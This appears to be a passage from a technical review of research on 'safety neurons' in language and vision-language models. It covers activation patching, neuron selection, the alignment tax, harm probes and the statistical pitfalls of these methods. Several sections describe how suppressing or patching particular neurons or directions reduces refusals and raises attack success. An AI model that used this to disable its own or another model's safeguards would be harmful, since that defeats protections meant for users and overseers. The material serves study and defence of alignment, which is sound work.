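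Chen and colleagues used (IA)³, which leaves the original weights alone and learns one multiplier for each MLP neuron's activation. Llama 2 has 352,256 of these multipliers, equal to about 0.005% of its weights. Every neuron keeps its input weights and its value vector, so it makes sense to compare its activation before and after training. But the attention heads can't change either, so any gain in safety has to start in the MLP neurons. Developers usually train far more of the network, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how this would affect their results.

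They ranked the neurons by a method they call *generation-time activation contrasting*. The instruction-tuned model writes a response to a prompt, and then both versions read the same prompt and response. Because the text is identical, any difference in activation comes from the training. If $a_i(t)$ is neuron $i$'s activation at the position that predicts response token $t$, and the responses contain $T$ tokens in total, the neuron's change score is

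$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(a_i^{\text{before}}(t) - a_i^{\text{after}}(t)\right)^2}$$

Suppose a neuron's activations over four tokens are 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 before safety training, and 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 afterwards. The differences are 0, 0.4, 0 and −0.3, so the score is 0.25. The neuron's average activation changed by only 0.025, because a fall at one token and a rise at another almost cancel out. The score reflects both changes but, unlike CETT, does not include the length of the value vector.

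The scores came from 200 prompts and about 40,000 response tokens. Selecting neurons by their activations at the last token of the prompt worked nearly as well for the instruction-tuned Llama 2, but much worse for the base model.

### Patching a whole reply

Ordinary activation patching changes a single prediction, but whether a reply is safe can depend on dozens of tokens. Chen and colleagues therefore repeat the patch for every token, which they call *dynamic activation patching*. Take the request "Can you help me steal an ambulance?", and suppose for simplicity that every word is one token:

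1. The safety-trained model reads the request, and the program saves the activations of the selected neurons.
2. The instruction-tuned model reads the same request. The program overwrites the selected neurons with the saved values and leaves the rest of the model to run as usual.
3. The program takes the most likely next token from this patched run, say "I", and adds it to the text.
4. Both models read the request followed by "I". The program saves a new set of activations, patches them in and gets the next token, say "cannot".

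This continues until the reply ends or reaches 128 tokens. The safety-trained model supplies activations at every step, but the patched model generates all the tokens. If the patched model had started with "Sure", that word would also have been in the safety-trained model's input and affected its next activations.

### How much safety the patch restores

A separate cost model scored each reply, with lower scores for safer replies and scores above 0 counted as harmful. A refusal to help steal an ambulance scored −19.6, while a list of pranks to play on a senile person scored 23.4. The scores had a correlation of −0.77 with harmlessness ratings from GPT-4, so they are a reasonable but imperfect measure.

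Chen and colleagues patched the 20,000 neurons with the highest change scores. The table gives average scores for two of their four benchmarks, BeaverTails and HarmBench. The last column, calculated from the other three, shows how much of the gap between the instruction-tuned and safety-trained models the patch closed.

| Model and benchmark | Instruction-tuned | Patched | Safety-trained | Gap closed |
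|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, BeaverTails | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
| Llama 2, HarmBench | 5.0 | −8.0 | −11.0 | 81% |
| Mistral, BeaverTails | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
| Mistral, HarmBench | 3.7 | −4.3 | −6.1 | 82% |
| Gemma, BeaverTails | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 1.0 | −8.1 | −11.9 | 71% |

The 90% claim seems to come from dividing the patched model's score on BeaverTails by the safety-trained model's score, which gives 93% for Gemma. But the unpatched Gemma model already reaches 60% on that measure, so the ratio overstates what the patch adds. Across all three models and four benchmarks, the patch closed on average about 84% of the gap between the unpatched and safety-trained models for instruction-tuned models, and 74% for base models. According to an unofficial summary, Paper Notes' *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, the revised study reports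 the share of the gap closed, which is a fairer measure, and adds a fourth model, Qwen2.5-3B, with results for instruction-tuned models ranging from 68% to 101%. The effect is still large, though often below 90%.

The patch did little damage to the models' general ability to predict text. On Wikipedia articles, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, stayed at 5.4 for the instruction-tuned Llama 2 and rose from 5.1 to 5.6 for the base model.

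The effect also transferred across datasets. Chen and colleagues selected the neurons on prompts from the DPO dataset, and all four benchmarks came from other sources. When they repeated the training five times with different random seeds, the lists of neurons and their rankings agreed by more than 95%. This shows that the random seed had little effect on the selection, but because all five runs used the same base model and data, it does not show whether other safety data would lead to the same neurons.

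### A control with almost nothing to copy

As a control, the researchers patched 20,000 random neurons, matching the number of safety neurons in each layer. This had no visible effect on safety, and the difference from patching the safety neurons was highly significant in every model.

The comparison with random neurons is less informative than it looks, because safety training hardly changed most neurons. In Llama 2, only 876 had a change score above 0.1, and a score of about 0.035 was enough to reach the top 20,000. Patching a random neuron therefore mostly replaces a value with a nearly identical one. The control shows that the *changes* that matter are concentrated in the neurons with high scores, but not that these neurons are especially suited to safety, since random neurons changed too little for patching to have much effect. A better control would use neurons that had changed just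 as much in a model trained for an unrelated purpose.

It is also unclear how much the patched neurons themselves contribute to the safe behaviour. As in the arithmetic transplants, the copied activations may already contain the answer. The highest-ranked neurons in Llama 2 and Mistral are mostly in the later layers, where the safety-trained model may already have computed a refusal. Patching would then copy that result into the other model. A few neurons in early layers might detect the danger, while thousands of later ones change only because their input differs.

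The training method allows a stricter test, in which researchers would copy the safety-trained model's multipliers for the 20,000 neurons into the instruction-tuned model and run it without a second model supplying activations. If its replies became as safe as the safety-trained model's, the changes that training made to those neurons would be enough to produce the safer behaviour. If not, some of the effect came from the rest of the safety-trained model.

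The neurons' value vectors reveal little about how the neurons make a reply safer. Under the logit lens, the vectors of the top-ranked neurons promote food words, conjunctions or closing brackets, none of which is obviously related to safety. Chen and colleagues say they identified which neurons affect safety but not how they do so.

### Safety and helpfulness in the same neurons

Training a model to be safer often makes it less helpful, an effect researchers call the alignment tax. To investigate it, Chen and colleagues ran DPO separately on seven preference datasets covering safety, helpfulness, reasoning and information extraction, and ranked the neurons by change score each time. The rankings for safety and helpfulness were strongly correlated, while those for reasoning and information extraction were much less similar to them. Gemma's ranking for one safety dataset didn't fit this pattern,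 perhaps because the dataset had only 740 examples.

Safety and helpfulness shared about 15,000 top-ranked neurons. If both lists contain 20,000, their Jaccard overlap is 0.6. Two random lists of that length in Llama 2 would share about 1,100 neurons. Part of the overlap could be a side effect of the training method. Because (IA)³ multiplies activations, the same percentage change produces a higher change score in a usually very active neuron, so some neurons might rank highly after almost any training. The weaker correlation with reasoning suggests that this effect doesn't explain all of the overlap.

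The researchers then copied the shared neurons' activations between a model trained for helpfulness and one trained for safety. Higher cost means less safe replies.

| Model | Helpful into safe: cost | Helpful into safe: helpfulness | Safe into helpful: cost | Safe into helpful: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | +9.7 | +9.3 | −12.9 | −3.5 |
| Mistral | +7.4 | +7.3 | −11.9 | −1.1 |
| Gemma | +2.8 | +2.1 | −8.3 | −2.9 |

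They conclude that the alignment tax arises because safety and helpfulness need different activation patterns in the same neurons. The results show that the shared neurons affect both scores, but both scores come from replies to BeaverTails prompts, many of which ask for something harmful. A more helpful answer to such a prompt is often less safe, whichever neurons produce it. Showing that safety training makes a model less useful in general through these neurons would require measuring helpfulness on harmless requests.

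The conflict may be avoidable. Each model was trained on only one kind of preference, and a model trained on both might use the same neurons in one pattern for harmful requests and in another for harmless ones.

In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) suggest instead that the alignment tax may arise because ordinary training lets refusal circuits drift into parameters that other abilities need. Refusal circuits are sets of MLP components that can produce a refusal by themselves. The researchers traced these circuits while safety-training Llama 3 8B and found that the overlap between circuits from successive stages of training fell from 98% to 78%. Unlike the first explanation, this one implies that developers could avoid much of the alignment tax by restricting what safety training may change.

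### Flagging unsafe replies in advance

If safety neurons reflect whether a model is about to comply with a harmful request, a program could read them before the reply begins. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe on activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the cost model would score the reply as harmful. They trained it on BeaverTails and tested it on four other datasets. These are the average accuracies for Llama 2:

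| Activations used | 150 neurons | 1,500 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Safety neurons | 77.8% | 79.4% |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 75.0% | 78.8% |
| Random neurons from the last layer | 75.4% | 78.5% |

Always predicting the more common label would be right 61.5% of the time on average, so the probe works. But its accuracy barely depends on which neurons it uses. With 1,500 neurons, random neurons from the same layers did slightly better than the safety neurons on three of the four datasets, and the safety neurons were ahead overall only on HarmBench. As with hallucination, the signal isn't confined to the neurons identified as safety neurons.

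The researchers also used a probe as a safeguard that refuses to answer whenever it predicts a harmful reply. The replies that got through were safer on average, both for models without safety training and for those with it. This doesn't show how often the safeguard would refuse harmless requests. At around 80% accuracy, it could refuse them often enough to annoy users.

### Training only the safety neurons

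Fine-tuning a model for another purpose can weaken the effects of earlier safety training, even when the data is harmless. If safety depends on a small group of neurons, developers might be able to train or protect only those neurons.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, tried this with a broader definition of a neuron: any row or column of a weight matrix, including those in attention. They selected the neurons that strongly influenced the model's internal state for every harmful request in a set. They then trained only these neurons, which contain less than 1% of the model's weights, on 50 examples of refusals. The share of harmful requests that Llama 3 8B Instruct complied with, averaged over direct requests and three kinds of adversarial prompt, fell from 65.5% to 2.0%. Accuracy on three general tests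 rose slightly.

For the problem of later fine-tuning, they developed a variant called RSN-Tune. They reasoned that training on a new task mainly changes *foundation neurons*, which the model uses for all kinds of text, and damages safety where the two groups overlap. RSN-Tune therefore strengthens only the safety neurons that aren't also foundation neurons. After further training on the GSM8K mathematics problems, the harm scores were:

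| Model | Without RSN-Tune | With RSN-Tune |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 41.0 | 26.0 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 79.0 | 41.0 |

The method cuts the harm by more than a third in one model and by almost half in the other, without making the mathematics training less effective. But scores of 26 and 41 are still far too high for a model meant to be safe. Either the fine-tuning also changed the separated neurons, or safe behaviour depends on other parts of the network.

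*NeST* (2026) updates only safety-relevant neurons, then reuses that update to restore safety in fine-tuned versions of the model. *SafeNeuron* (2026) instead keeps the identified safety neurons fixed during preference training. This pushes other neurons to learn the same behaviour, so that the model no longer relies on a small group. If this works as intended, how developers train a model partly determines how many neurons its safe behaviour depends on.

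In three models, Yu and colleagues restricted safety training to a single refusal circuit containing less than 1% of the parameters. They report that this lowered harmfulness by 63% compared with ordinary training. Their figures imply that about 2.5% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with about 7% after ordinary training, which had already removed most of the harm. The restricted models also refused 58% fewer harmless requests and kept 99.6% of their original capabilities. Restricting training to random circuits of the same size worked less well, so the choice of parameters made some difference. These results fit the idea that confining the updates reduces the alignment tax, but they do not show whether the effects of safety training survive later fine-tuning.

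Developers can also preserve safety without selecting any neurons. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) tested methods from continual learning, a field that tries to keep models from losing old abilities as they learn new ones. These methods preserved safety in Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B during fine-tuning on three tasks. The best method, DER, replays stored examples during the new training. A neuron-based method needs to do better than this to justify the extra work of finding the neurons.

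A model that seems to have lost its safe behaviour may still have the mechanisms behind it. Wang (2025), in *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*, argues that later training masks these mechanisms with stronger task-specific functions. Switching off neurons related to reasoning made harmful responses much less frequent, while switching off random neurons had no effect. If so, protecting safety neurons from change wouldn't be enough, because training could mask them without changing them.

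### Concentrated or spread out

The 20,000 safety neurons make up 5.7% of the neurons in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. This is about a hundred times as many neurons as Arora and colleagues needed for subject–verb agreement. The group has no clear boundary. Safety improved gradually as Chen and colleagues patched more neurons, and they stopped at 20,000 because the score was by then close to the safety-trained model's.

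Patching one set of neurons can show that it is sufficient for a behaviour, but not that it is the only sufficient set. As with the verb circuits, other neurons might be able to produce the same behaviour.

Yu and colleagues found signs of this kind of redundancy. Their program learns an on/off switch for each of about a million MLP components to find a small set that produces refusals by itself. Several runs on the same model found different circuits that all worked. Their average overlap was 0.26, equivalent to two sets of 100 components sharing about 41. That is far more than expected by chance, but most of each circuit could still be replaced.

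The search may, however, create some of these refusal circuits rather than find them already working in the model. The three base models refused between 16% and 48% of harmful test requests, while circuits taken from them refused 100%. Choosing among a million switches is a form of training, and it could assemble a refusing network from parts that don't normally work together. A circuit that refused every request, harmful or not, would also score 100% on this test. The different circuits therefore show that many combinations of components can produce refusals, but not that the intact model uses all of them.

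The neurons selected also depend on the data used to find them. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) applied the selection method of Zhao and colleagues to ten sets of harmful requests. In four chat models, between 48% and 62% of the neurons selected for at least one set were selected for all ten. After they removed neurons that also mattered for harmless requests, this share dropped to between 14% and 19%. They conclude that current methods don't reliably identify a safety region independent of the dataset.

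This measure is much stricter than the overlap between two lists. If ten lists of 100 neurons share 90, and the other ten in each list are unique to it, the score is only 90/190, or 0.47. The first set of results is therefore compatible with a large stable core. The second set is more damaging because it covers only the neurons that supposedly serve safety. Even there, a score of 0.16 could mean that all the lists share about two thirds of their neurons, if the rest are unique to each list.

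The evidence is consistent with safety training substantially changing a minority of neurons, many of which also have other functions and can partly compensate for one another. Other experiments suggest that refusal may depend on very few neurons. Both could be true if those few neurons act early and thousands of later neurons then produce the refusal.

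## Safety neurons for text and for images

Many current chat models are vision-language models (VLMs), which accept images as well as text. An image encoder turns a picture into a series of vectors, which enter the language model alongside the vectors for the words, and the same MLP neurons process both. Developers have done most safety training on text. If a harmful picture led to a refusal through the same neurons as a harmful sentence, that training should carry over to pictures.

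*VLM-Guard* (2025) reports that adding vision easily undermines the safety alignment a model has learned from text. It attributes this to a gap between the model's representations of images and text, which blurs the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. The eleven models tested in *VLSU* were over 90% accurate when the text or the image alone clearly showed whether a request was safe, but only 20 to 55% accurate when the answer depended on both together.

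Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, looked for an explanation in individual neurons. They ran the same search on ten models with 2 to 32 billion weights, once with harmful text and once with harmful images. They use "neuron" more broadly than usual, counting the two input branches of a gated neuron separately and including coordinates of the attention and MLP outputs. Arora and colleagues had found that MLP output coordinates are poor units for circuits.

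### From a million candidates to 500

The text search used 900 harmful and 900 harmless requests. The image search used 2,417 harmful and 2,417 harmless pictures, each with the same neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown, so that only the picture could indicate harm. Both searches kept only the harmful prompts that the model refused and the harmless ones that it answered, and linear probes were then trained to tell the two groups apart. A neuron scored highly if its average activation differed greatly between the groups relative to its usual variation. This reduced about a million candidate neurons to between 1,800 and 2,300 per model.

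Li and colleagues say that labelling prompts by the model's behaviour makes the probe detect refusal rather than harmful content. But every refused prompt they kept is harmful and every answered one is harmless, so the probe can't distinguish refusal from harmful content.

The researchers next tested the 500 highest-ranked candidates causally. One neuron at a time, they replaced its activation on harmful prompts with its average over harmless ones. They then measured how much this lowered the total probability of the tokens that usually begin a refusal, averaged over 250 prompts. Using this average instead of zero kept the model close to its normal state, with the length of the residual stream changing by less than 0.5% on average.

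### Separating effects from chance

Patching almost any neuron changes the output slightly, so the researchers needed to know how large an effect to expect from a neuron with no special role in refusal. They patched 300 control neurons from outside the candidate pool, spread across the layers in the same proportions as the candidates. The effects of these controls form the *null distribution*. If $\overline{\Delta P}_n$ is candidate $n$'s average effect, and the controls' effects have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its score is

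$$Z_n = \frac{\overline{\Delta P}_n - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the controls lower the refusal probability by 0.1 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and a candidate lowers it by 1.3 points. The candidate's score is then (1.3 − 0.1) / 0.4 = 3. If the controls' effects follow a normal curve, a neuron from the same distribution would score at least 3 with a probability of about 0.0013, which is the candidate's p-value.

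With 500 tests, a cutoff of 0.05 would let through about 25 neurons even if none of them mattered. Li and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among the accepted ones. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank $k$ with $0.05 \cdot k/m$. It then finds the highest rank at which the p-value is within its limit and accepts everything up to that rank. Here are five invented p-values:

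| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.02 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No | No |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | No | No |

The neuron at rank 2 misses its own limit but is accepted because the neuron at rank 3 meets its limit. The neuron at rank 4 would have passed an uncorrected cutoff of 0.05. A stricter method, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, would accept only the neuron at rank 1.

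In a list of 88 neurons, the correction should allow about four false findings on average if the p-values are accurate, but there is reason to doubt that they are. If only one neuron in 500 has an effect, a neuron needs a p-value of 0.0001 to be accepted, and 300 controls are too few to show directly how often such extreme effects occur by chance. That frequency has to be estimated from a normal curve, which may underestimate it.

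The controls also match the candidates by layer, but not by how much their activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts. The probe selected candidates for large differences, so patching a control probably changes its activation much less than patching a candidate does. The random neurons that Chen and colleagues used as a control for their safety neurons had a similar weakness.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends another null test, which is to run the same analysis on a network with random weights. For probes, this eliminated some false discoveries and substantially reduced the measured effects. The test would be a useful check on the screening stage but not on the patching, because a random network has no refusals to disrupt.

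### Self-repair and backup neurons

Testing neurons one at a time can miss some that matter, because other parts of a model may compensate for a disabled neuron, an effect called *self-repair*. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described how disabling one attention layer caused another to increase its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured self-repair for single attention heads. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but disabling the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3.

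Some of this compensation is a side effect of normalisation. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream, so normalisation scales up every remaining contribution, the reverse of how entropy neurons work. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as only a rough guide. Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, disabling the head removes both contributions, and the logit falls by only 0.3.

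A component that looks like a "backup" may have been active before the ablation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) gradually weakened the signal from one or two key neurons while four models judged whether statements were true. In 52 of the 81 later components they examined, support for the correct verdict rose steadily as the signal weakened, and the component never suddenly switched on. They argue that these components constantly counteract the key neurons, and that ablation only releases them. They tested only this task, on instruction-tuned models, so safety neurons may behave differently.

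Li and colleagues ran their search three times to find backup neurons. After each round, they held the confirmed neurons at their average values on harmless inputs, collected new activations, retrained the probes and tested new candidates against new controls. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three rounds of the text search found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. Across the ten models, the first round found between 38% and 78% of the final list.

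Repeating the search finds more neurons, but they aren't necessarily backups. Removing the confirmed neurons from the pool makes room among the 500 candidates, so a neuron confirmed in the second round may simply not have been tested in the first. A backup's effect should grow once the other neurons are disabled. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backups after removing a set of primary components. In GPT-2 Small, removing the primary attention heads exposed the known backups. In a good control, removing other heads did similar damage but did not expose them.

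Backups also don't always appear. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed circuits for the concept of animacy from four models and searched again, but found almost no working circuit in what remained.

### Results in ten models

For each model, the table gives the number of confirmed neurons and the percentage of harmful images it refused when given the neutral request. The last two columns show the change in this refusal rate, in percentage points, when the researchers held all the text neurons, or all the image neurons, at their harmless averages.

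| Model | Text neurons | Image neurons | Images refused | Change, text neurons | Change, image neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 1 | 62.1 | −24.5 | +6.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 | 4 | 56.3 | −26.3 | +24.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 | 3 | 89.2 | −14.5 | +7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 | 1 | 88.7 | −25.6 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 9 | 93.4 | −32.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 130 | 8 | 50.8 | −9.2 | +5.3 |
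| InternVL3.5-8B | 82 | 5 | 57.8 | −13.6 | −2.1 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 | 9 | 55.4 | −24.3 | −6.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 123 | 0 | 89.1 | −26.4 | – |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51 | 0 | 10.4 | +0.2 | – |

The text search found 88 neurons per model on average, around 0.01% of the total. They affected refusals of harmful text in every model, including on a dataset that the search hadn't used. Accuracy on a general knowledge test changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested, so general damage to the models is unlikely to explain the effect on refusals.

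The image search found only 40 neurons across all ten models. No single neuron passed the test in GLM or Gemma. The GLM result is uninformative because the model refused only about 6% of the harmful images used in the search. The Gemma result is more interesting because that model refused over 90% of them.

Li and colleagues don't report how many neurons appear in both lists, which would most directly answer the question in their title. The overlap is at most nine neurons in any one model. Across all ten models it is at most 34, because six of the image neurons are MLP output coordinates, which the text search didn't cover.

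Patching the text neurons made nine of the ten models refuse fewer harmful images, and the refusal rate fell by an average of 20 points across all ten. Patching the image neurons had no consistent effect and increased refusals in six of eight models. This suggests that models use some of the same neurons to refuse harmful text and harmful images, even though the search for image neurons rarely identified them.

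It is less clear whether the shared neurons take part in the decision to refuse or only produce the usual wording of a refusal. In Gemma, patching the text neurons reduced replies with standard refusal phrases by 23.5 points on the new text dataset, but reduced refusals as judged by GPT-4o by only 2 points. Most of the affected replies must still have been refusals in different words. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the two reductions were almost equal, at 22.5 and 21 points. The search favours neurons that affect wording, because it measures the probability of typical opening tokens. If text and images share only those neurons, the model could still recognise harm differently in each.

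### Is safety for images spread out?

Li and colleagues conclude that safety for text is localised, while safety for images is diffuse, with no small group of neurons responsible. But the few image neurons had large effects on held-out images from the detection set, with a median drop in refusals of 17 points. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one coordinate accounted for a drop of 40 points. These effects did not transfer to a separate set of images, where that coordinate had no effect and the change was less than 4 points in seven of the eight models.

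They infer that these neurons respond to surface features of the detection images. That is plausible, but over 82% of the harmful images came from a single source, whereas the harmful text came in equal parts from three sources. Neurons identified using more varied images might transfer better.

Their other evidence comes from directions in the residual stream. They found the directions that best separate harmful from harmless prompts, removed different numbers of them and compared the results with removing random directions. These are the changes in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusals of harmful images, in percentage points, with the difference calculated from the other two rows:

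| Directions removed | 1 | 5 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected directions | −30 | −33 | −53 |
| Random directions | −5 | −11 | −25 |
| Difference | −25 | −22 | −28 |

For images, one direction has nearly as much effect on safety as 50 once the effect of random directions is subtracted. Li and colleagues conclude that safety for images needs at least 50 directions, because the effect keeps growing up to that number, but most of this growth also occurs with random directions. In three other models, the image effect grew by 9 to 35 points between five and 50 directions. These models were not compared with random directions, so it is unclear how much of the growth is specific to safety.

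For text, the effect levelled off after five directions, which the researchers interpret as safety being concentrated in those directions. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, however, those directions changed refusals by only 5 points, far less than the text neurons did, so they seem to capture only a small part of what makes the model refuse harmful text.

### A different picture from activation contrasts

Studies that select neurons by comparing average activations have found more safety neurons shared between text and images. In *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) took the 3% of neurons in each layer that contributed most on harmful prompts and removed those that also ranked in the top 3% on harmless ones. They report moderate overlap between the neurons for harmful text and those for harmful images.

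Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SafeNexus*, used a similar method to identify safety neurons for text, images and audio, and kept those that appeared in all three sets. Suppressing these shared neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 29.1% to 45.2%, while suppressing random neurons raised it to 30.4%. They conclude that a small group of shared neurons largely governs safety for all three types of input.

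The two accounts are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. Suppose 1,000 neurons each raise the probability of refusing a harmful image by 0.03 percentage points. If their effects add up, the group raises it by 30 points, but no single neuron would stand out from controls whose effects vary by 0.4 points. An activation contrast could find this group, along with many neurons that have no effect. Testing neurons individually excludes most of those with no effect but would also miss the group. Finding few image neurons this way is therefore not evidence that text and images share few safety neurons.

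Li and colleagues expect that making models safer with images will require safety training on visual representations, because developers can't rely on the text mechanism to work for images. In partial support of this, all ten models refused more often when a picture contained a written harmful request than when it showed a harmful scene, which suggests that text inside an image reaches the mechanism more reliably. But the text neurons also affected image refusals, which suggests that some transfer happens. The study didn't train any models to measure this transfer. A direct test would be to train a model for safety on text alone, then check whether it refuses more harmful images and whether the text neurons account for the change.

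## Whether different selection methods find the same neurons

The disagreement over whether text and images share safety neurons probably comes partly from how the researchers chose the neurons. The same problem affects comparisons between the other behaviours, because almost every study used a different method:

| Behaviour | Selection method | Data | Neurons selected | Stability check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
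| Arithmetic | Exact patching of single neurons | 100 prompts per operator | 3,200 per operator | Average overlap between operators: 0.54 |
| Two-step questions | Gradient attribution (RelP) | 50 questions, one at a time | 257 for the Dallas question | None known |
| Chain of thought | Vocabulary projection of very active neurons | 20 GSM8K problems | 113 | None known |
| Confidence | Vocabulary projection of long value vectors | None needed | 6 in GPT-2 Small | Similar lists in base and chat models, in a later study |
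| Hallucination | Sparse probe | 2,000 TriviaQA responses | 0.001 to 0.035% of the model | Overlap of 0.45 to 0.69 between resampled datasets, in a later study |
| Safety training | Activation contrast | 200 prompts | 20,000 | Over 95% agreement between training seeds |
| Safety for text and images | Probes, then exact patching | 1,800 text requests, 4,834 images | On average 88 for text and 4 for images | None known |

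The table can't show whether the methods would select the same neurons for the same behaviour in the same model. The stability checks also differ in strictness, because resampling the data is a stricter test of a list of neurons than repeating the training with another seed.

Selection methods are likely to disagree somewhat because they use different criteria. An activation contrast measures differences in activity. Attribution and patching measure effects on the output, while vocabulary projection covers only direct effects on it. A sparse probe keeps a neuron only if it adds information that the other selected neurons lack.

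### Two neurons with the same signal

Sparse probes have a further problem when several neurons carry nearly the same information. Suppose neurons A and B both have an activation of 1 on every false answer and 0 on every true one, and a hallucination probe needs a score of 2 on false answers. It can divide the weight in many ways:

| Weight on A | Weight on B | Score on false answers | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
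|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

All three versions classify the answers equally well. The L2 penalty, which adds up the squared weights, is lowest when the neurons share the weight. The L1 penalty is the same for all three, so a trivial difference in activation can decide which neuron the probe keeps. If B's activation on false answers is 1.01, B alone can reach a score of 2 with a weight of 1.98, and the L1 probe drops A. In another sample of questions, A might average 1.01 and B 1, and the probe would drop B. The two lists of selected neurons then have a Jaccard overlap of 0, although the two probes give almost identical scores. With an L2 penalty, the same 1% difference only moves A's weight from 1 to about 0.99 and leaves B's at about 1.00.

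Cavus and colleagues cite Zou and Hastie (2005), who showed that the L1 penalty chooses arbitrarily among correlated variables. Zou and Hastie proposed combining the L1 and L2 penalties, which tends to keep correlated variables together.

Comparing an L1 list with an L2 list, as Cavus and colleagues did for hallucination neurons, can reveal the problem, but the L2 list isn't necessarily better. Suppose ten near-copies of a neuron carry the strongest signal, with a total weight of 2, and an unrelated neuron has a weight of 0.5. An L1 penalty gives one copy the full 2, so that copy ranks first. An L2 penalty spreads the weight across the copies, giving each 0.2, so the unrelated neuron ranks above all ten.

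The arbitrary choice of neurons can also affect accuracy. Two runs on the NQ-Open questions produced probes with AUROCs of 0.628 and 0.702, and Cavus and colleagues attribute such differences to variation in the L1 selection.

### Good probes with poor rankings

A probe can be accurate without having learned the property it is supposed to detect. Hewitt and Liang introduced *control tasks* in 2019 to check for this. Suppose a probe is meant to recognise nouns. For the control task, the researcher gives every word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "doctor" might always be 1 and "table" always 0. These labels contain no grammatical information, and a probe can predict them only by memorising words. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two accuracies:

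$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe that scores 95% on nouns and 90% on random labels has a selectivity of 5 points. One that scores 90% and 60% has a selectivity of 30 points and is better evidence that the activations represent nouns, despite its lower accuracy. Comparing a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on random labels matters most when the same words appear in the training and test data.

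*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) uses selectivity in a wider test of ranking methods. It mainly studies a multilingual version of BERT and covers properties such as tense, number and gender in nine languages. Its neurons are the 768 coordinates of a layer's output, not MLP activations, so the exact results may not carry over to the neurons in the table above.

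They compared three rankings. The first, Linear, uses the size of the weights in a linear probe. Gaussian assumes that each coordinate follows a bell curve and repeatedly adds the neuron that most improves its probe. Probeless, their own method, is an activation contrast that needs no probe. If $q_i(z)$ is neuron $i$'s average activation on words with the value $z$, such as past tense, its score is

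$$r_i = \sum_{z,z'} \lvert q_i(z) - q_i(z') \rvert$$

Researchers had usually evaluated a ranking by giving its top neurons to the same probe that produced it. High accuracy could then come from a good ranking or just from a good probe. Antverg and Belinkov separated the two by testing both probes with all three rankings, those rankings reversed, and a random ranking, across 156 combinations of language, property and layer.

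In almost half of these, every ranking beat the random one, which beat every reversed one. In the rest, one probe with a random or even a reversed ranking did better than the other probe with its own ranking. This was often the Gaussian probe, but it was also less selective once it had enough neurons, which suggests that it was memorising words. With few neurons, the linear probe was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking than with its own.

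Each probe generally did better with a ranking in the right order than with the same ranking reversed, so the rankings had some value. But a probe's accuracy alone doesn't show how good the ranking is. Gao and colleagues partly avoided this problem because they used the same kind of classifier for their selected neurons and for random ones. Their comparison shows that their selection is better than chance, but not that it is better than another method's.

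### Information that the model doesn't use

The second pitfall is that a probe can read information from neurons even if the model doesn't use it. Antverg and Belinkov tested this by changing the top neurons in each ranking and recording which word BERT then predicted. They aimed to change one property and nothing else. For example, when they intervened on tense, "makes" should have become "made", and "make" or "prepared" counted as failures.

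Setting neurons to zero had little effect. In most cases, they could remove about 400 of the 768 coordinates in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without any more errors. They then tried shifting the neurons towards the values typical of the other tense, number or gender:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha_i\,\big(q_i(z') - q_i(z)\big)$$

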